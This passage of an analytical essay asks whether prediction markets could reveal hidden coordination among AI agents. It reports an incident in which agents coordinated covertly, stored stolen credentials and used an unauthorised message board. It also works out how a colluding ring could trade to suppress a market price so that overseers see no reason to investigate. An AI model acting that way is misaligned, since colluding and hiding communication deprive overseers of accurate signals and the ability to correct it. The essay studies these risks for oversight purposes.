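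This counts against the optimists' argument that many potential informants make a leak likely. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so is about six in a million. Either the chance for each agent was far lower or the agents' choices were not independent. The second explanation is plausible because about 95% of the agents ran on a single research model. The evidence is limited, however, because Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and those ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The 1,200 agents also had no reward for reporting, so their silence does not show what they would have done with a trading account and a reason to want money.

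### What an informant could earn

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who lifts the price from p0 to p1 makes b ln(p1/p0) if the answer is yes. The price can't pass $1, so she can never make more than

b ln(1/p0).

With b = $1,000 and a starting price of 5 cents, that limit is $2,996. She would have to risk more than she could win to get near it. Lifting the price to 99 cents would earn her $2,986 if the developer confirmed the coordination and cost her $4,554 if it didn't.

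An employee who puts the chance of confirmation at 40% would do better to stop at 40 cents, where she stands to gain $2,079 or lose $460. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the expected profit of a trader who moves the price to her belief q:

b [q ln(q/p0) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p0))].

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, which measures how far her belief is from the old price. This employee's expected profit is $556.

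On an exchange without a sponsor, an insider's profit has to come from other traders. Kyle's model, in which the insider hides among noise traders, shows how much she can expect to make. *On Information Controls* (2026) explains that the market maker in this model sets prices to break even.

In the simplest version, the asset's value v has average p0 and standard deviation s. The insider buys x shares, and the noise traders buy a random number u, with average zero and standard deviation n. The market maker sets the price at p0 + λ(x + u), where λ is the amount by which each extra share raises the price. On average the insider gains v − p0 − λx on each share, so her expected profit is

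x(v − p0 − λx).

This is largest when x = (v − p0)/(2λ). If she trades this way and all the variables are normally distributed, the market maker breaks even when λ = s/(2n). Her expected profit, averaged over everything she might learn, is then

ns/2.

Twice as much noise trading means twice the profit for an informed trader, because she can trade twice as many shares for the same movement in price. A yes-or-no contract priced at 5 cents has a standard deviation of about 22 cents. If noise traders' purchases typically vary by 1,000 shares, she can expect to make about $109. This figure gives only the rough scale, because the contract's value isn't normally distributed. It suggests that an informed trader would earn very little from a contract with few noise traders.

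The possible penalty is much larger than the employee's expected profit of $556. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an April 2026 enforcement action in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that a US soldier had used classified intelligence to trade a Polymarket contract about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. If losing her job and defending herself would cost the employee $300,000, a one-in-540 chance of being caught would cancel her expected profit.

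An insider could reduce her risk of being caught by trading less. *On Information Controls* extends Kyle's model by adding a trade size above which the authorities investigate and prosecute the insider, and by letting her pass part of what she knows to a friend who trades for her. Small orders and partial tips are safer, but the price then reflects less of what she knows.

An agent that betrays its ring could lose whatever the ring is coordinating to obtain, and nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on that. Several of the agents in the July incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others. A possible profit of $3,000 might not tempt such an agent to betray the group, even if it had an account to receive the money.

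### Why informed traders wait or bluff

Without a sponsor or noise traders, informed people may not trade with one another at all. Suppose an employee offers to buy 1,000 "yes" shares at 10 cents. The seller loses whatever she gains, so he has to ask why she wants them. If the likely reason is that she has seen something in the logs, he should refuse. Raising her offer doesn't help, because she would offer 20 cents only if she thought the shares were worth more than that. This is the idea behind the no-trade theorem. Chen and colleagues explain that rational traders who start from the same beliefs and care only about expected profit will not trade in an unsubsidised market, however much their private information differs.

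Noise traders solve this problem because an offer may then come from someone who knows nothing. A sponsor's subsidy also solves it, and can induce even a lone informed trader to reveal what she knows. Neither guarantees that she will reveal it promptly, though. The scoring rule rewards honesty in a single trade, but a trader who can return later may earn more by first holding back or misleading the others.

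Whether an informed trader should wait depends on how her information relates to other traders'. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that a trader's expected reward is proportional to the new information she reveals, given what the others have already revealed. The first to trade takes most of the reward when two traders' findings overlap, but the second gains more when one finding makes the other more useful.

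Suppose two auditors run separate tests on one developer's logs for hidden messages between its agents. The prior probability that the agents exchanged such messages is one half, each test is right 80% of the time, and the tests err independently. With b = $1,000, the first auditor to trade expects to make $193 and the second only $126, because the second finding partly repeats the first. Chen and colleagues proved that when findings are independent given the truth, as they are here, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly and as soon as they can.

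Now suppose the auditors inspect two different developers, each with an independent one-half chance of having agents that posted messages. The contract pays only if both did, so it starts at 25 cents. An auditor who has found posts can raise the price to 50 cents immediately, for an expected profit of $144. If she lets the other auditor trade first, the price is equally likely to move to 50 cents or to zero. If it moves to 50 cents, she knows the contract is worth $1, and she makes $693. If it moves to zero, she makes nothing, so her expected profit from waiting is $347.

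Chen and colleagues found that honest, immediate trading is not an equilibrium when the findings are independent of one another and jointly determine the outcome. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen showed that if the number of trades is fixed in this setting, a trader whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished, so the traders "race to delay". They cite a laboratory study by Jian and Sami in which human traders who all knew the trading order in advance behaved as Chen and colleagues had predicted.

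With hidden coordination, colleagues who have read the same logs would therefore probably trade quickly, while people at different companies who hold separate fragments of the evidence would tend to wait. The price would then be slowest to reflect the evidence when the coordinating systems come from several developers, which is also when combining information would help most.

A trader can also bluff by betting against her own information to deceive others. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, gives an example that fits the earlier contract on whether two agents picked the same file name. Suppose the second agent picks name A 51% of the time. An auditor who sees that the first agent picked A should buy, since a match is slightly more likely than not, but she sells instead. The other auditor, who has seen that the second agent also picked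 A, takes her sale to mean that the first picked B, and sells until the price is near zero. She can then buy shares worth $1 for almost nothing. The trick fails if the other auditor suspects it, but then he can't learn much from honest trades either.

A ring may bluff for reasons other than trading profit, such as keeping the price low so that nobody investigates. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, studied traders with this kind of outside motive. If everyone is certain that a trader has such a motive, the market can often still combine all the information, because she can make a costly trade that others have reason to believe. If they are unsure whether she has one, and it could be large, they can no longer rely on her trades and the price no longer reveals everything. Traders in a contract on hidden coordination would face this uncertainty,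 since they are betting on whether a ring exists.

The sponsor can discourage waiting by paying less for later trades. Chen and colleagues showed that if the rewards shrink over time, the price approaches the fully informed one at an exponential rate. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) compares three remedies for what it calls "reticence or deception" and also favours discounting. In its version the liquidity parameter falls over time, so a trade costs more the longer a trader delays it. But somebody who first learns of the coordination late in the contract's life then has less reason to trade on it.

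### Contracts that pay on exposure

A contract on hidden coordination pays if somebody exposes the coordination before the deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a group of agents is colluding and, if it is, a 10% chance that anyone will confirm this in time. Assuming no false confirmations, the fair price is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 cents. An overseer who reads this as a 4% chance of collusion underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. To recover the 40%, she would have to divide the price by the chance of exposure, which she doesn't know. If that chance were 50%, the same price would imply only an 8% chance of collusion.

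The chance of exposure also determines how much a trader can expect to earn from knowing the secret. Someone who learns for certain that the agents are colluding should raise the price only from 4 cents to 10. With b = $1,000, her expected profit is $34. If the contract paid out on whether the agents were colluding, rather than on whether they were exposed, the price would start at 40 cents and she could make $916.

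A bet on a true claim can lose if confirmation comes after the contract's deadline. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages on a message board since May, but a contract on whether OpenAI would confirm unauthorised communication among its agents by 31 July would probably have paid the "no" side, because OpenAI described the board publicly five days after that date.

A ring can profit from the same gap between truth and exposure. Suppose the price is 30 cents and the ring buys "no" shares until it falls to 5 cents. With b = $1,000 it pays $1,792 for 2,097 shares. If nobody exposes the ring, its profit is

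1,000 × ln(0.95/0.70) = $305.

If somebody does, it loses the whole $1,792. So the trade makes money on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 305/2,097, or about 14.5%.

If the ring thinks its chance of exposure is 5%, the scoring rule also makes moving the price to 5 cents its most profitable single trade, with an expected gain of $201. The market is then working correctly, and its price is an accurate forecast of exposure, but an overseer who treats that price as evidence against collusion will be misled.

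Once the ring has bought the shares, it has a further reason to hide. It is $2,097 better off if the secret holds than if it comes out, so cutting the chance of exposure by one percentage point is worth about $21 to it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a similar incentive in a model where two traders bet on an outcome and then help decide it by voting. Once the first trader has pushed the price up, her best vote is yes, whatever the second trader does. If she expects him to trade as well, she may stop at a price that leaves him some of the profit, which gives him a reason to collude with her. A ring might likewise leave "no" shares cheap enough for a wavering employee to buy, which would give the employee a stake in staying silent.

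### How optimists answer

Optimists can reply that a sponsor who wants better information should pay more for it. With b = $100,000, an informant who starts from a price of 5 cents could make up to $299,573, which might outweigh a real risk to her career. But the ring's potential gains and losses also grow a hundredfold. Its trade from 30 cents to 5 would now earn $30,538 if it escaped exposure and cost $179,176 if it didn't, so keeping the secret would be worth $209,714 to it. A larger subsidy makes a false price more expensive to create, but it also pays more to a ring confident of staying hidden.

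Rewarding honesty in every circumstance costs the sponsor even more. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) identifies three conditions that scoring-rule markets need for traders to be truthful. Traders must report in an order fixed beforehand, each may report and influence the others only once, and each must expect that considering others' opinions won't reduce her payoff. A public exchange can't enforce these conditions. Ghoneim and Williamson designed markets that don't need them, but the sponsor's worst-case loss rises by what they show is the smallest possible amount.

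The sponsor could instead direct the money towards people with proof. *Evidence Markets* (2026) modifies Hanson's rule so that traders can submit evidence with their forecasts. A trader whose evidence improves on what the market already has gets a different liquidity parameter from the previous trader, which changes how much she can win or lose. This could let an employee with a log file win or lose more. A ring that traded next without evidence would get the same parameter as the employee, but the sponsor would already have the file.

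A longer deadline helps with the problem of exposure. If a real ring has a 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance over five years is 41%, and the fair price in the earlier example rises from 4 cents to about 16. A trader who knows the collusion is real can expect to make $170 instead of $34. The ring's trade from 30 cents to 5 goes from a profit to an average loss of $553. However, traders have to tie up their money for five years, and at 5% annual interest a dollar paid at the end is worth 78 cents today. A long contract also works poorly with a rule that pays less for late trades, because much of the evidence may arrive in the later years.

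The optimists' best hope may be informants outside the ring, who have no stake in its success. If two of them know the same secret, each has reason to trade before the other. The ring's own trading might even help them. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) added a manipulator to a model like Kyle's and found that uncertainty about the manipulator's target price can make the market more accurate. The manipulator's trades increase the profits of informed traders, which gives others more reason to become informed. This works only if someone outside the ring can find out about the coordination.

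In July some Hugging Face staff were such outsiders, but they had only part of the evidence. They knew about the attack and had already replaced some of the stolen credentials, while OpenAI's staff had found credentials among files that the company's agents had stored elsewhere. Each company's information was far more useful when combined with the other's, and traders do best to wait in that situation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two compared what they had. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face's own investigation found an address belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

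## The view that AI traders would collude inside the market

Many of the traders are AI systems, and they might coordinate on the exchange itself. The arguments so far have covered only coordination that happens elsewhere, with people and agents bringing news of it to the market. AI traders who collude need not care about the event that a contract describes. They may only want to earn more than they would by competing, with a price that is inaccurate or slow to adjust as a side effect. An overseer who checked the price for signs of collusion among AI agents could then be relying on a price that colluding agents had set.

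### What a ring of traders could gain

Suppose five agents each learn that a contract priced at 10 cents is worth 40. As in Kyle's model, the price rises in proportion to total orders, here by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares, and everyone pays the final price. If the agents compete, each does best by buying 500 shares, given what the others buy. The price then rises to 35 cents on average, and each agent makes $25. If they act as a single trader, each buys only 300 shares, the price rises only to 25 cents, and each makes $45.

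The two cases follow benchmarks that *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) derives for competing traders and for a perfect cartel. With k competing traders, one round of trading closes k/(k + 1) of the gap between the price and the true value. A cartel closes half of it, however many members it has. Compared with the same number of competing traders, a cartel of five therefore holds back much more of the price movement than a cartel of two. Later rounds may close the rest of the gap, but an observer would see the price move late.

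The cartel's extra profit comes from whoever trades against it. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, agents trade mainly against the sponsor, and colluding earns them nothing extra. The employee in the earlier example could expect to make $311, and anyone who arrived later with the same information could expect to make nothing. Five agents with that information and equal chances of trading first can expect $62 each, the same as if they agreed to split the money. Dividing one trade among many accounts doesn't raise the profit either, and only helps the cartel hide. Collusion for profit is therefore mainly a problem for order-book exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi.

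On those exchanges, market makers could also collude by keeping their spreads wide, like the two programs that quoted 58 and 62 cents. Someone who thinks the contract is worth 61 cents then can't profit by trading, so the price doesn't reflect her information. In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, the finance professor Colliard describes his research with Foucault and Lovo on programs that set such quotes, which stop trying new prices too soon and settle on ones that seem the most profitable but are not competitive.

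Colluding AI agents can also exploit some schemes that pay for forecasts directly. Suppose an overseer asks two agents for the probability that a group of other agents coordinated. She pays each a fixed fee plus $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that proves right. One agent thinks the probability is 20% and the other thinks it is 80%. Acting alone, each maximizes its expected payment by reporting what it believes. But if both report 50%, together they receive $446 more than if both had been honest, whichever answer proves right.

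Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that a coalition whose members disagree can do this under the three most common scoring rules. The overseer pays more and sees a consensus that doesn't exist. An intermediary who collected forecasts from many people and submitted one figure for all of them could keep the difference without their knowing. For Hanson's market rule, Chun and Shachter proved the result only if an outsider trades before each member and ignores what the members have done, conditions they call "rather strong". Copies of one model with the same information would probably not disagree, so they would have little to gain this way.

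### How trading algorithms learn to collude

Economists first studied this behaviour in simulated shops. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs came to charge more than competing firms would, and they learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran similar programs and forced one of them to cut its price. Its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, which left the first program worse off than if it had kept its price high.

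Dou and colleagues put the same type of program, called a Q-learner, into a financial market. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation. After every round it corrects one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The constant α, which is 0.01 in the main simulations, sets how much weight a single result gets. The program often picks orders at random at first, but later it almost always picks the order with the highest estimate.

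In the main simulations, two Q-learners traded an asset whose true value they knew. The asset paid out at the end of the round, and a new one replaced it. The other participants were noise traders, a market maker and a group of investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was low. The Q-learners couldn't communicate, and saw only the current value and the previous round's value and price. Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times and let each run continue until neither Q-learner had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

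The programs learned to collude in two ways. The first arose when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news. The programs learned to place cautious orders and to punish each other for trading more aggressively. After an unusually large price movement, which suggested that one of them had traded harder than usual, both traded aggressively in the next round, cutting both their profits. To test this, the researchers added an unexpected order that made the price jump. The programs ignored the smallest jumps but responded to all the larger ones with similarly heavy trading, which had weakened by the second round. They captured about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and so earned about 10% more than competing traders. When the researchers stopped showing them the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

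Punishment works only if the price is good evidence of what the other program did, so it fails when heavy noise trading hides cheating. It also fails when few investors ignore the news. The market maker then concentrates on pricing the asset accurately, and informed traders have to guard their private information so carefully that the price reveals little about their orders.

In those conditions the programs still colluded, but by mistake. Suppose a program's table gives a large order an estimate of $100, and one round of bad luck costs the program $5,000. The estimate falls to about $50. If a smaller order has an estimate of $90, the program switches to it and seldom tries the large order again. Equally good luck would have raised the estimate to about $150, but the program would then have kept placing the large order until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Estimates that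 are too low therefore last longer than estimates that are too high. The effect is strongest for large orders because noise affects their profits most. Both programs end up trading cautiously, and both earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call the first route to collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. More noise trading weakened the kind that relied on punishment and strengthened the kind that came from mistakes, so the programs did best when noise was either very low or very high. Adding informed traders weakened both.

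Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that these programs made none. This distinction matters little to someone who relies on the price, since the price is worse either way. The objection is more important for a contract on hidden coordination, because without an agreement there may be no insider to trade the contract.

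Better software may eliminate the mistaken kind of collusion. Tran and Yu reproduced it in a plain version of Kyle's market, without the investors who ignore news. Their Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive order sizes to those of a cartel, yet when one was made to trade more aggressively, its rival didn't react and the cheating was profitable. The bias disappeared once each program also learned what its other possible orders would have earned. A developer can estimate much the same thing for a prediction-market bot, because the payoff is known after settlement and past prices are on record.

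### What language models have done

Language models have learned about cartels from their training text, so they may not need millions of rounds to form one. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at a price halfway between the buyer's and seller's matched offers. In the main experiments, the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could message each other in ten sessions but not in another ten.

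In some sessions another model read the sellers' messages for signs of collusion, and the prompt warned sellers that they could lose their trading licences. In others, a fictional chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers who didn't keep healthy profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
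| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher prices and their asking prices drew closer together. A separate model that rated their private reasoning also found more coordination. Oversight lowered the price, but had almost no effect when the sellers were under pressure to make money. Neither messages nor pressure raised the sellers' total profit. Under pressure they earned about $16 per lot instead of $10.50, so they probably sold fewer lots. The profit figures are also imprecise, and the ranges with and without messages overlap.

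Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies midway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market, so a price of $96 may reflect hard bargaining as much as collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also reports that language-model traders in double auctions approached the competitive price less reliably than human traders do, so a price away from that level is weaker evidence of collusion than economists would normally assume.

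Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied AI sellers that set prices for competing products. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Two sellers instructed to value future profits met the 5% condition after 195 rounds on average, with prices 22% above the competitive level. Three sellers took 208 rounds, four took 542, and five never met the condition.

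These counts measure how soon prices agree, which can happen without collusion. Two sellers told to care only about the current round took 159 rounds to agree, and they settled at the competitive price. The price levels are more informative. Two sellers charged $1.80, three charged $2.00, and four charged $1.63. With five, the lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51, which Keppo and colleagues put at 3% above the competitive level. But they used the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five, so the five were still charging about 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers made the collusion weaker and less stable but did not restore full competition.

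Differences between the sellers also affected collusion. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one reduced the excess over the competitive price from 22% to 10%. When one of two patient sellers couldn't see the other's past prices, the excess fell to 7%. A language model and a Q-learner never settled on a common price. But a large and a small model, both patient, colluded almost as well as two large ones, with the small one following the large one's lead.

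The threat of punishment for cheating holds a cartel of self-interested traders together, but high prices can't show whether anyone would punish a cheat. To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a market while it was running, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. They ran this test on thirteen language models that had received instructions but no special training, in either Kyle's market or the pricing game.

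No trader punished a rival unless it was instructed to. Only 2 of 140 tests on uninstructed traders showed a significant reaction, about what chance would produce. Most of these traders earned no more than they would have under competition, so they had no cartel to protect. In the pricing game, one of the nine models, GPT-5.2, matched a rival's price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It also wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, so a monitor that reads what agents write could raise many false alarms. When traders built on a smaller model could send messages, most of their messages proposed acting together, but none of these traders threatened a rival or responded when one cheated.

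Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for profit. A model trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival. A second, trained against a rival that copied its last price, learned to keep prices high but never learned to punish price cuts. A third, trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, learned to match the cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, the second and third models earned the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level. Only copies of the third model made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs, while cuts of up to 5% remained profitable.

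The researchers trained models with at most four billion parameters, and the strongest model they tested as a trader was GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Their test would also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. Still, it shows that agents can earn a cartel's profits without anyone enforcing the cartel, so unusual profits or prices are poor evidence of a ring that would hold together if a member cheated.

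### Whether a ring would last on a prediction market

A ring that relies on punishment lasts only if its members expect to meet again. In the example of the five agents, suppose one of them cheats while the other four keep to their 300 shares. It does best to buy 900, which earns it $81 instead of $45. If the others then compete with it for good, it makes $25 on each later contract. By a formula that Keppo and colleagues derive for two sellers, cheating doesn't pay if each contract's profit counts for at least

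(81 − 45) / (81 − 25) = 0.64

times as much as the profit on the one before. That weight has to allow for the chance that no similar contract will follow. A contract on whether one company's agents coordinated settles only once, so if the same traders are unlikely to meet over another, the weight is close to zero and the threat is empty. Contracts on daily sports results keep coming, and there the weight may be close to one. They also resemble the simulations of Dou and colleagues, where a new asset arrives every round.

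Two market makers who quote prices in one contract for months interact repeatedly, so each can punish the other for undercutting. But if they know when trading will end, neither can punish the other after the last round, so neither has a reason not to undercut in it. Since both will undercut in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment there can't deter undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Learning programs may never reason this way, and the argument doesn't apply if the contract closes whenever a company makes an announcement, because then nobody knows which round is the last.

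The public trading records that help an investigator find a ring also help its members enforce its terms, and so may help the ring stay together. If the other four agents would notice cheating only a quarter of the time, the required weight rises from 0.64 to 0.88. Polymarket's international exchange lets anyone see every wallet's trades, which makes cheating easier to spot, although a member could cheat through a wallet the others don't know. On Kalshi, members would have to infer cheating from prices.

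Outsiders threaten a ring more on a real exchange than in the simulations, which fixed the number of traders. Anyone with money can undercut a four-cent spread. Someone who knows that a 25-cent share is worth 40 can buy it and wait for settlement, without persuading other traders that she is right. But she needs the information first, and while many people study a football match, perhaps only the ring's members know what a group of AI agents has been doing. A contract on that subject may also attract only two or three regular market makers, and collusion in the pricing experiments was most stable with numbers that small.

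Many bots may also run on the same few models. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues says that identical algorithms help collusion but are not necessary for it. It compares traders who rely on similar models to shops that buy their pricing software from one supplier, who then coordinates them whether or not anyone intended it. The training runs by Tran and Yu also suggest this, since a habit of matching price cuts kept prices high when the model was paired with a copy of itself. Language models and Q-learners failed to settle on a price together, which suggests that a market with several unrelated kinds of trading software would be harder to rig.

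All these calculations assume that each trader seeks its own profit. Some agents in the July incident behaved differently, risking failure at their own tasks to help the others. Agents with a common aim have little reason to cheat one another, so they don't need the threat of punishment to keep them cooperating. They could hold back from trading even on a contract that settles only once, where a ring of profit-seekers would probably break up. However, any informed outsider can take the money they forgo. This kind of ring may be more worrying for an overseer, and experiments in which every agent tries to maximise its own profit provide little evidence of how often it would form.

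### Evidence from live markets

All the experiments above took place in simulated markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading agents built on language models. Some of these agents already trade in public arenas, with real or simulated money, but no study in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Without such records, collusion would be hard to establish afterwards. The heavy bot trading on Polymarket shows that there are enough bots for collusion to matter, but not that they collude.

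Evidence from other live markets suggests that AI traders could collude. Keppo and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and colleagues that pricing algorithms raised sellers' margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. That fits the experiments in which similar agents colluded most easily. Human dealers have colluded too. In 1994 Christie and Schultz reported that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Dou and colleagues count this among the evidence for collusion in financial markets.

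A price that adjusts slowly or a wide spread on a prediction market could have innocent causes. Market makers quote wide spreads when they fear that the next trader knows more than they do, which is a reasonable fear with contracts about secrets. Galanis's agents left some prices far from the truth, apparently because the reasoning was too hard for them. Tran and Yu could distinguish collusion from habit because they could copy the whole market and make one agent deviate. Outsiders can't do that with Polymarket or Kalshi. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or comparing how rivals respond to deviations in similar markets, which gives less precise answers.

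## Whether prices have moved before secrets came out

Trading records can partly settle the disagreement between optimists and sceptics. Prices should have moved towards secrets well before the public learned them if informed people trade early and honestly, and late or not at all if they stay out or wait. The best-known cases concern human secrets: alleged misconduct at a crypto company, product launches at OpenAI and two military operations. Somebody seems to have profited from inside knowledge in all four, but an overseer will notice only if the price moves before the news and by more than it moves in an ordinary week.

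### The Axiom contract

In February 2026 a crypto researcher known as ZachXBT announced that he would soon name a company whose employees, he believed, had profited from trading on nonpublic information. Polymarket then let customers bet on which company he would name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026). Coin Insider's *Polymarket Bets Ahead of ZachXBT Reveal Raise Insider Trading Questions* puts the market at $40 million. He named Axiom, a crypto trading platform. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a bet on hidden misconduct, because it concerned wrongdoing that company insiders might have known about and an outsider was about to expose.

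Axiom became the favourite only late on Wednesday 25 February, and ZachXBT had published the investigation by Thursday. At least 12 wallets together made more than $1 million, according to TodayOnChain's *Polymarket bettors appear to have insider-traded on a market*, a summary of CoinDesk's reporting. The most successful, predictorxyz, bet $65,000 when the price was 13.8 cents and made $411,600, according to ForkLog's *Insiders net over $1m from ZachXBT investigation*. That bet would buy about 470,000 shares at 13.8 cents each. TodayOnChain reports that the trader paid 14 cents on average, so even a purchase this large seems to have barely moved the market.

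Axiom took the lead on Wednesday night, with less than a day to go, but an observer would have had trouble telling whether insiders or rumours had put it there. ForkLog cites a researcher who counted 3,630 addresses that had bet on Axiom. Only 56.2% of them made a profit, although Axiom was the right answer. The others presumably sold too early or lost the money on "no" shares. Three wallets made more than $100,000 each, but two lost more than $100,000 each, so the size of a bet didn't show who was informed. A short trading history was a better clue, since eight of the ten biggest winners had hardly traded before, but that count was made only after the result.

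The winners may have known nothing about the misconduct. TodayOnChain suggests that Axiom employees learned of the report when ZachXBT contacted them. An employee contacted this way could bet on her company's name without knowing whether the accusation was true. ZachXBT traced the money behind predictorxyz to someone who used Axiom under the handle JustADegen, but nobody has established who that is. The person could be an employee, an employee's friend or a customer who guessed well.

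If the tip came from ZachXBT's own enquiries, his investigation found the misconduct and the price revealed the result shortly before he published it. Polymarket created the contract only after he had announced that he had a culprit. Traders could also be almost sure that a name would appear soon, so someone certain of the answer expected to make 86 cents on each share bought at 14 cents. If publication had been only 10% likely, as in the earlier example of a contract that pays on exposure, even the best-informed trader would have expected to lose 4 cents a share and would have had no reason to buy.

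### OpenAI's launches

Employees of AI companies have apparently traded on their employers' secrets. In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reprints part of a WIRED report, adds that the company revealed neither the employee's name nor the trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, had separately searched Polymarket's records and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI, going back to March 2023. The positions were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

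In the most striking cluster, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI released its web browser in 2025. The wallets may have belonged to 13 people or to one. Unusual Whales' figures cover the amounts bet but not the prices, so they don't show whether the bets moved the price enough for an outsider to notice. One of the older trades is easier to explain innocently. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, a new wallet bet that he would return and made more than $16,000. The dispute was already public, so the trader could have made that money by guessing.

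The dismissal is encouraging evidence for the optimists because it shows that at least one person in the position of the employee with the troubling logs was willing to break a confidence for money. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had praised the site's "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

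But a launch date is much easier to trade on than covert coordination among agents. The people working on a product know its launch date without having to piece anything together, and the company will soon confirm it. Leaking the date a day early also does the company little damage. None of this is true of the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026, whose importance some of them didn't recognise. Employees who consider trading on a more serious secret also now know that OpenAI has dismissed a colleague for trading on confidential information.

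### The strike on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the hours before, six new wallets bought "yes" shares in a contract on whether the US would strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents, and made about $1.2 million. One account, Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke and made about $553,000. These details come from Mitts and Ofir. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) cites Mitts and Ofir for the same trades but wrongly places them before an Iranian strike on Israel in October 2024.

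*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reconstructs the price of this contract from Polymarket's records. The last figure is from Mitts and Ofir.

| Time | Price of a strike by 28 February |
|---|---|
| 30 January | about 60 cents |
| 21 February | 20 cents |
| One day before the strike | 7 cents |
| 71 minutes before the news | 17 cents |

The price more than doubled in the last day, which is consistent with informed buyers having arrived. An observer would still have had little reason to react, because at 17 cents the contract was cheaper than a week earlier and far cheaper than in January. A similar contract, on a strike by 31 January, had reached 78 cents on 14 January and then expired worthless. An alarm set at 17 cents would have gone off weeks too soon, and one set at 50 cents would have given a false warning in January and then missed the attack.

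Traders had not dismissed the possibility of a strike. On 21 February, when the 28 February contract cost 20 cents, a strike by 31 March cost 63 cents and a strike by 31 December cost 75. Fan and colleagues read such a set of contracts, which they call a deadline ladder, as one forecast with two parts:

price for a deadline = chance that it happens at all × chance that it happens by then, if it happens.

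"At all" here means by the last deadline on the ladder. If the chance of a strike by the end of the year is 75%, a price of 20 cents for a strike within the week implies a chance of 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, that a strike would come within the week if it came by the end of the year. The owners of the six wallets probably got their advantage from knowing the date.

A sponsor could similarly list contracts on hidden coordination with several deadlines. Their prices would show whether traders doubted that the coordination would ever be confirmed or only that it would be confirmed by June. Even the contract with the latest deadline would price the chance of confirmation rather than the chance that the coordination exists.

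### The capture of Maduro

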